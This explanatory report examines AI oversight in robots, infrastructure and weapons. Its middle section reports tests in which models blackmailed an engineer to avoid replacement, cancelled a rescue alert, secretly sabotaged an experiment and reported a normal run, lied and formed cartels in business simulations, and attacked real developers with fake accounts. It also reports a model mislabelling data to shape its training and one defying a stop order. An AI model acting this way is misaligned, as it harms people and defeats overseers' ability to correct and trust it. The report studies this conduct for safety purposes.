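Limits on force work best when engineers know what the robot will be holding. A robot that pushes with 50 newtons, about the weight of five litres of water, exerts 5 newtons per square centimetre if the force is spread over ten square centimetres of padded palm. That is a firm push. The same force exerts 2,500 newtons per square centimetre if the robot pushes with two centimetres of a knife edge that is a tenth of a millimetre wide. For this reason, engineers following ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, assess the tool together with the arm, but a general-purpose robot may pick up a tool that nobody has assessed.

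Alt and colleagues argue that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact and so miss harm that comes later through an object, as with the knife. This criticism is slightly too broad, since ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, lists incorrect autonomous decisions among its hazards. But such decisions are hard to test for when a robot can attempt almost anything. Perlo and colleagues add that current rules are ill-suited to highly autonomous machines that keep learning, because a robot may behave differently a year after passing its test.

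Most robots that must touch things still work behind fences, according to Alt and colleagues, but regulators have begun to make exceptions. TechSpot reports that South Korea has approved a trial in which 20 humanoids share factory workspaces with people, exempt from the usual barriers but with additional safeguards. A factory is a sensible place for such a trial because everyone there is an adult who can learn how the robots behave.

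Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about existing methods in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think that existing good practice "if properly applied" could reduce those risks. This is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and their paper deals mainly with attackers who take over robots, not with accidental errors. Good practice is also not always properly applied, as when Uber switched off the working Volvo emergency brake in its test car.

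They make an exception for robots that combine very capable AI with high mobility, dexterous hands and powerful onboard computers. For these, they recommend building in safety from the start, favouring specialised designs and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities, though they concede that most restrictions would have an economic cost. Specialisation would limit the harm from poor judgement as well as from attackers. A robot that works only with bins of brackets can't hand anyone a knife, but people want a home robot largely because it can use whatever is in the kitchen.

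## Tests in which a model recognises the harm and causes it

A better model might recognise a danger that a weaker one misses, such as handing a toddler a knife, but this helps only if it changes what the model does. Since 2025, researchers have recorded many cases in which a language model described an action as harmful or forbidden and took it anyway. Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and the few real incidents happened online. None of these models was operating a physical machine.

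### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that gave each model a job at an invented company and access to its emails. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. Anthropic had first seen this behaviour in its own Claude Opus 4, but it tested 16 models and found that the behaviour was not unique to Claude, as Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment*. Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

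The models could recognise blackmail. In one run, a model whose goal was to serve American interests wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", but it went ahead because it could no longer serve that goal if it were decommissioned.

The study's most extreme scenario came closer to giving a model control of a building. An executive was trapped in a server room, and the model could cancel the automatic alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it. In the blackmail scenario, explicit instructions not to cause such harm made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

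These situations were contrived, since an employee would rarely learn of their dismissal and their manager's secret from the same inbox. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the scenarios as stress tests. The rates therefore don't show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers later suggested that the models had treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in science fiction. That explanation supports the objection that the tests were unrealistic, but it isn't reassuring about physical assets, because a real emergency at a chemical plant would also resemble the opening of such a story.

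### Teaching a model the reasons

A follow-up paper, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces the blackmail mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That training carried over poorly to tasks in which the model could act, a case of distribution shift.

The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much training text, it fell to about 1 per cent.

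A very different set of examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked as well with a twenty-eighth of the text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test, but a perfect score can be misleading. After training on imitations of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their checks cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do catastrophic harm.

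Models from several companies also fail in newer scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a model works as a research assistant on a fictional AI project whose leaders have overruled its objections to an experiment. In one trial, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that the key was "to intervene subtly". It secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported a normal run, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions.

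Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. The other 11 models interfered secretly in only one of their 220 runs combined. Many of them halted or altered the experiment without permission and then told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so they warn against using the rates to rank models.

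Open interference is less dangerous than secret interference because people can respond to it. With a physical asset, however, they may find out too late to undo the effects. A model that shut a water main on principle could burst the pipe even if it reported the action at once.

### A vending business told to do whatever it takes

The models in these scenarios had a grievance or faced replacement. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which also runs real shops with AI managers, reported misconduct by a model that was only running a business. In a simulated vending test, Andon Labs told the model, Claude Opus 4.6, to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The model started with $500 and finished the simulated year with an average of $8,017. Gemini 3 Pro held the previous record of $5,478.

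Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers about buying only from them and lied to customers about refunds, Inc. reports. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund, then reconsidered and kept the money. In a version of the test where several agents ran machines at the same location, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this months later, according to Futurism. When competitors were desperate for stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

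The instruction to do whatever it takes is a reason for caution about these results, because a model may treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is allowed. But owners also give managers blunt targets and still expect them to pay promised refunds.

The bank balance was also a proxy objective. Every unpaid refund left it higher, while the customer's lost trust lowered it only if the simulation included that effect. In a real shop, payment software could send each promised refund automatically, so the model would have no chance to withhold it.

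Newer Claude models have not steadily improved on this test, even though training ended blackmail in another set of scenarios. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and had dropped the other tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* later reported that deception had returned. Fable 5 invented a competing offer to pressure a supplier, and in other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 5 later set a record of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

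### The attack during a British security test

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Anthropic offers the model only by invitation, for defensive security work. AISI had set it a standard exercise, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Mythos 5 instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, into approving it. iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that the maintainer refused and that AISI has found no resulting harm.

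AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among Mythos 5's 43, and the company called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI compared the incident to one OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July.

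Mythos 5 had referred to the people it attacked as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the attack.

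Once about four facts had been added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was outside its task. With all 16 added, it still attacked in every run.

A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 per cent, and even 4 per cent would be alarming for a model in charge of a gas main.

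Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when someone asked, but that knowledge often did not affect what it did. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacks included any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often persuaded itself, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was fictional. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers who use such assistants keep one too. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because the bad arguments always favoured carrying on.

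The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each with a chance to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
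| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models that never attempted delivery gave different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would not work. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if it had an easier opportunity, but an owner who knew only that neither model attempted delivery might trust both equally.

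Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may behave better only when they suspect a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89 per cent of runs, it stated that the responses from its tools were fabricated, so it may not have believed that a real person could be harmed.

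### Not knowing a rule and not being governed by it

Entering a missing rule can correct a model that lacked it, but a model that breaks a rule it already has needs a safeguard that works regardless of its information. Suppose an AI model controls a farm's irrigation with the goal of saving the crop, and during a drought the authorities forbid farms to pump from the river. If the model pumps because it never received the order, the farmer can solve the problem by entering it. If the order is on file and the model pumps anyway, sending it again may achieve nothing. The farmer then needs a lock on the river pump that the model cannot open, and a meter that reports directly to the farmer.

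Real incidents can be hard to sort into these two kinds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models seem to have lacked a fact, but Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning in one incident biased towards treating its targets as simulated, so better information might not have been enough there either.

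Several remedies from earlier cases, such as a list of the café kitchen's equipment, only supply missing information, so they do not restrain a model that already has the relevant facts and disregards them.

Human approval can help in both situations, provided the reviewer has evidence from a source other than the model. Motivated reasoning produces explanations that make the action look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's automated monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in the company's earlier incident. For the river pump, the reviewer should check the water meter before reading the controller's account of why it needed to pump.

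The replays suggest that a program could also ask a fresh copy of the model about each risky action and block any that the copy calls harmful. Mythos 5 judged the attack more accurately when questioned separately than while carrying it out. The copy would need accurate information, because with few of the added facts it would often have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise.

The copy might also change its answer if it knew how the answer would be used. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction. The correct label was "non-compliant". When Claude Mythos Preview read that this label would help train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of attempts. When the researchers reversed the consequence, it gave the wrong label in 16.7 per cent. A stricter definition of the label cut the errors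 to 6.7 per cent, but the model then mostly failed to give a valid label, usually because it declined to give one. Anyone who uses one model to check another should therefore ask narrow questions, let the checker decline, and send the cases it declines to a person.

A safety envelope works whether a model doesn't know a rule or disregards it, because the lock on the river pump holds whatever the controller's reasons. Where there is no such lock, as with the villagers' flood road, people depend on a supervisor who knows the custom and on a model that honestly reports what it is about to do. Gemini falsely reported a normal run, so owners cannot take honest reporting for granted.

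Concern for others can also lead a model to exceed its authority. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked for a company founder who was hiding a payment to himself. In some runs it altered the records for him, and in another it sent warnings to his investors from his own laptop after he had told it to stop. If the model had misread the accounts, the warnings would have done the same damage to an innocent man. Refusing to continue would have avoided both outcomes. But refusal is a good rule for a machine only if the machine has a safe fallback state. A mine can flood, for example, if its pump stops.

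### How serious the risk is now

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, based mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

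If models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, that protection weakens as they improve, even if they also behave better. Anthropic described its Mythos Preview model as its best-aligned so far, meaning the most reliable at doing what people intend, but also as probably its riskiest in this respect. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains this with Anthropic's comparison to mountain guides, whose skill leads clients to hire them for more dangerous climbs. A water company might likewise give its most trusted model control of the valves that can do the most damage. METR's judgement concerned the models and uses that Anthropic had assessed, so the company would need a new assessment before giving the model that control, even if the model had not changed.

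## Power grids, water works and machinery: the rules on human oversight

Automatic controllers have done much of the work in power grids and water works for decades, so an AI system there usually takes over a job from a simpler machine. In December 2025, security agencies from seven countries advised operators on how far AI should take over such jobs, and in 2026 the European Union changed the timetable for its binding rules. Both the advice and the rules rely on people noticing a fault and stepping in, but with some equipment there is no time to do so.

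### Control and protection

Engineers call the computers and devices that run physical equipment operational technology. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and eight partner agencies wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance divides this technology into layers, following a standard scheme called the Purdue model, and lists uses of AI in each. The last column of the table adds an example from an invented water works.

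| Layer | What it does | Uses of AI | The water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Measure and move things | Supplying data to train models | A chlorine sensor and a dosing pump |
| 1: local controllers | Regulate one process | Small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state | A controller that sets the pump's speed |
| 2: local supervision | Shows operators a process and takes their commands | Early warnings of equipment faults | The operator's screen |
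| 3: site-wide supervision | Keeps records and supports the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations | A record of every dose |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Manage the company | Language models and agents for business tasks | Chemical orders and shift reports |

Models that make predictions from sensor data typically run in layers 0 to 3, close to the equipment. Language models typically run in the business layers and may use data exported from the plant.

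Plants also have protection devices that are separate from the controller. While the controller continually adjusts a process to keep it near a target, a protection device acts only when a measurement passes a limit, and then shuts equipment down regardless of the controller's commands. In the water works, one such device has its own chlorine sensor and cuts power to the dosing pump if the reading is too high. Unlike the backup in a Simplex architecture, it can stop the process but not run it. Because the device limits the harm an AI controller can do, the AI should not be able to change the device's settings.

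### Milliseconds and minutes

A short-circuited power line has to be disconnected faster than a human could approve it. Current heats a line at a rate proportional to the square of the current, so a fault that drives 20 times the normal current through a line heats it 400 times as fast as usual. If automatic protection disconnects the line after 100 milliseconds, the line receives as much heat as in 40 seconds of normal operation. If an operator took two minutes to read the alarm, find the cause and disconnect the line, the fault would produce more than 13 hours' worth of heat, and the line would melt long before the two minutes were up.

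Slower equipment can still produce too many decisions for a person to review. A controller that adjusts 40 valves every five seconds makes 28,800 adjustments an hour. An operator who spent ten seconds on each could review 360 an hour.

People control the protection on a power line in advance, by choosing the current at which it will act. This works well for a device with one simple rule, which an engineer can test on a bench. It is harder for a trained model, because nobody can test every combination of readings the model might receive.

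Other decisions leave plenty of time for human review. In a hypothetical example from CISA's guidance, a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. That gives a maintenance manager time to question the prediction, inspect the generator and order a part.

### The agencies' guidance

CISA's partners were two other US agencies, the NSA and the FBI, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their guidance is voluntary and has four principles:

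1. Understand the risks of AI and train staff to deal with them.
2. Consider whether AI is the right tool, or whether an established technology would do.
3. Set clear responsibilities, and test the system away from the working plant first.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The guidance is firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant. It warns that they can produce plausible but false information. Their output is also usually partly random, so the same reading may produce different responses. Language models have become much more reliable since the agencies wrote this, but a safety engineer still has good reason to want a device that responds identically every time. The tests in which models recognised a harm and caused it anyway are another reason for caution.

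CISA and its partners say that people remain responsible for physical safety, however much of the work an AI does. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices them. If an AI does change how a plant runs, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person must step in. The AI could then make thousands of small adjustments on its own and need approval only for unusual ones.

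Every process that uses AI should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch. They should also keep their manual skills and check the AI against independent evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or their own senses. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network to the AI, so that an attacker who takes over the AI has no permanent route into the network.

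Operators should also compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks the chlorine dose once a minute and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand. This produces about 526 false alarms a year. If there are four real faults in that year and the model catches them all, only about one alarm in 130 is real. After a few months, operators may stop investigating the alarms.

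The guidance leaves unclear which actions an AI may take alone. It recommends a human in the loop for active control, but it also lists load balancing by small models in local controllers, and load balancing often has to happen faster than a person can respond.

### Four ways to divide the work

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, address this by matching the type of oversight to the decision. They add a fourth mode to the usual three and say when each is suitable:

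- **Human out of the loop**, for routine operation and for stabilising equipment within milliseconds. The system must have safety limits and a fallback.
- **Human on the loop**, for steady operation and maintenance forecasts.
- **Human in the loop**, for restoring service and other decisions with serious consequences.
- **Human in command**, for crises. People set the goals and limits, and decide when a problem must go to someone more senior.

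A single blackout could involve different degrees of human oversight. Automatic protection disconnects a damaged cable before anyone knows about the damage. Reconnecting the street can and should wait for human approval, because a repair crew may still be touching the cable. If there is too little power for everyone, officials have to decide whether a hospital or a water works gets power first.

The scheme is sensible, but Sharma and Pursiainen support it with argument and earlier research rather than tests. Its weakest point is the change from one mode to another. A person or program has to recognise that a routine fault has become a crisis, and the operators then take over when they are least able to cope because, as Sharma and Pursiainen note, stress narrows people's attention and increases misjudgements.

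Fast automatic action can also spread a failure. If each of 100 controllers may disconnect up to 5 megawatts of demand, a mistake by one is minor. If all 100 run the same faulty software, they could disconnect 500 megawatts at once. There should therefore be a limit on what the controllers can do together, as well as a limit on each one.

CISA and its partners base their argument on known weaknesses of AI, and Sharma and Pursiainen base theirs on research on crises. Neither argues from particular outages that AI caused. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show how AI might cause one. A grid operator uses an AI assistant to search manuals, incident reports and notes on the network. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. A tired human operator who is short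 of time approves the action, and it puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other software then reuses the false information, which delays the recovery.

The assistant in this story has no operational authority. Human approval fails because the operator either has no independent reading from the line or has no time to look at one.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest requirements for permitted uses on "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 covers human oversight. It applies first to the provider, the company that develops the system, and the provider may leave some measures to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to make it possible for overseers to:

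- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

These are close to the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. Article 14 does not explicitly require giving the overseer enough time to act, though it says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". It also allows the oversight to vary with the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. A controller that acts within milliseconds could probably comply if people can monitor it and switch it off, even though they cannot veto its individual actions.

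Few laws mention automation bias, as the AI Act does, but making operators aware of it is a weak remedy. The experiments on vigilance suggest that people who know they should pay attention still lose concentration. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, for example, but the water company decides whether one operator has to watch twelve plants overnight.

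### Which systems count, and from when

The high-risk category includes AI systems that serve as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

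The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of high-risk systems, including an AI pressure sensor for drinking water and a system that adjusts traffic lights. Systems that forecast electricity demand do not count as high-risk, and neither do those that warn a grid's control centre of possible outages. The Commission reasons that such a warning is only one precaution among several, and that a false one causes no outage. But a missed warning could have serious consequences if operators have come to depend on the system.

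The electricity examples are also hard to tell apart. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, while one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not. A grid company could reasonably think that both descriptions fit its software.

The amendments postponed the rules, which had been due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU's reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

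| AI system | When oversight rules apply |
|---|---|
| Safety component in water, energy, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in machinery | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |
| Design already in use or on sale before its date | Only after a significant change to the design |
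| The same, but intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under the exemption for existing designs, a private water company could install a high-risk system in November 2027 and run it for years without complying with Article 14, as long as the design did not change significantly. The supplier could also keep selling identical copies. A public authority with the same system would have to comply by August 2030.

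The amendments removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's 2023 law on machine safety, that reflect the AI Act's rules on human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, notes that the regulation's existing health and safety requirements still apply in the meantime, but that it has no harmonised standards for AI yet. Until those exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act.

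### Does an oversight rule make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green criticised rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they call for. Worse, the policies can make a flawed system look legitimate, because an agency can point to the person supervising it. When the system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame that person. Similarly, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber after the Tempe crash.

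Green would make the institution responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

The best reply to Green is that Article 14 adds human oversight to the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. Overseers are meant to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after a system has met these requirements. It is also easier to tell whether a decision was right in a physical plant than in many of the government cases that concerned Green, such as bail, where an official may never learn whether a refusal was right. Operators of a water works can measure the chlorine in the water.

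A water company can also test its overseers, which is close to what Green recommends. Suppose it adds 20 simulated faults to ordinary shifts over several months and the operators catch 12. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their true catch rate would be about 36 to 81 per cent. A rate in that range would be too low for the company to make them its main safeguard. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so Green's criticism still applies to a company that appoints overseers without testing them.

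### An AI that sets the chlorine dose

Chlorine dosing shows how the guidance and Article 14 would work together. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and far too much makes the water unsafe to drink. Suppose the invented works treats 500 cubic metres of river water an hour. Substances in the water use up some of the chlorine, so

*chlorine left* = *dose* − *chlorine used up*.

On an ordinary day the water uses up 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, and the AI adds 1.5 to leave 0.5. After a storm washes soil into the river, the water uses up 2 milligrams, so the right dose is 2.5. An AI that has learned only from dry years may keep adding 1.5, in which case the chlorine runs out before it has killed all the germs.

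An AI that controls chlorine dosing would probably count as high-risk because it controls the step that makes the water safe, though the Commission's examples do not mention it. A supplier could call the AI an optimiser that saves chemicals, and argue that separate protection would catch a dangerous dose. The draft does exclude a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because independent safety systems remain in place, but that tool does not control any safety function.

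Water works operators have more time to respond than power grid operators. If treated water spends half an hour in a tank before it leaves for the town, a sensor near the entrance that detects an overdose within two minutes gives them 28 minutes to act, while a sensor at the exit gives them none. The provider therefore has to consider where the sensors are as well as what appears on the screen.

Stopping the AI safely also takes planning. If the stop button halts only the dosing pump, untreated water flows to the town. If it also shuts off the water supply, a town reservoir holding 3,000 cubic metres runs dry in six hours. A better fallback is a conventional controller that adds a fixed dose per litre. An operator can then adjust the dose after testing the water by hand.

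| | CISA's guidance | Article 14 | The dosing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Limit active control without a human in the loop | Match oversight to risk and autonomy | The AI may move the dose by 0.3 milligrams per litre from its usual level, and needs approval for more |
| Knowledge | Check the AI against other evidence | Enable overseers to detect anomalies | Operators see a separate sensor and test samples by hand |
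| Power | Be able to return to conventional or manual control | Enable overseers to override the system or stop it safely | One switch brings back the conventional controller |
| Overreliance | Keep manual skills | Keep overseers aware of automation bias | Operators set the dose themselves one day a month |
| Language models | No safety decisions | No separate rule | A language model may draft the shift report |

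With these arrangements, an AI that recognises the effect of the storm can raise the dose to 1.8 milligrams by itself, but must ask before going to 2.5. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the works stops sending water to the town and relies on the reservoir while it calls someone in. If the AI does not recognise the effect, the separate sensor shows the chlorine falling and sets off an alarm.

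Local knowledge can still matter. Suppose the operators have always phoned a dialysis clinic before a large increase in chlorine, because chlorine that gets past the clinic's filters could harm its patients, but they never wrote this down. A dose of 2.5 milligrams is right for the town and within every limit, and no sensor detects the clinic. The approval step gives an operator who knows about the clinic a chance to phone it. If the company has moved approvals to a control centre 200 kilometres away, the operator there may not know to call.

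## Weapons: from the Patriot missile to the Iran war

Soldiers in an air-defence battery may have to accept or reject a computer's classification of a target before they can ask anyone. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American soldiers in that position destroyed two friendly aircraft with the Patriot, a system that shoots down planes and missiles. They hit a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, according to FlightGlobal. The Tornado's crew, Kevin Main and David Williams, and the Navy pilot, Nathan White, all died, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

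Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written for classifying and engaging targets, and it did not learn from data as current AI models do. The shootdowns are therefore evidence about how people supervise a fast automatic weapon, whatever kind of program controls it.

### A mode designed for nuclear war

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the crew authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it. These are roughly levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

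*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's rules for automatic firing to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, heard this from one of the manufacturer's engineers. Commanders would have accepted a high risk of error in a nuclear war, but Patriot works much lower, in skies that also contain friendly aircraft.

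Early studies, some of them Hawley's, found Patriot's rules too "brittle" to handle ambiguous targets, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to manage each interception, so crews switched to automatic. The Army judged the results a triumph and began to trust the mode. Hawley warned against that trust in a 1992 paper, which the Army ignored. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

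### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed against such missiles. Friendly aircraft are supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that this system "performed very poorly". It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links between air-defence units were also weak, so a battery could be "very much alone", without the information that might have exposed the error.

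After losing the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference caused a battery to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode, so a launcher fired when it became ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

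The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He had the authority to prevent the launch, but he did not understand what his order would do. Separate controls for "prepare" and "fire" would have given him the second look that commanders wanted.

Trusting the computer was dangerous because real missiles were rare compared with coalition flights. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, and the board was confident that it had stopped at least eight. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Patriot shot down two aircraft by mistake. That is about one loss in 20,500 missions, but the two errors made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. A soldier who believed every missile warning that led to a launch would have been wrong almost one time in five.

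Crews were poorly prepared to doubt the warnings. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army conceded that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The Defense Science Board found that the Army had taught operators to trust the software. Hawley adds that the Army shortened their training after 1991 and used less experienced crews, and that its own investigators criticised the training for "rote drills". A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this, as the vigilance experiments discussed after the Uber crash also suggest.

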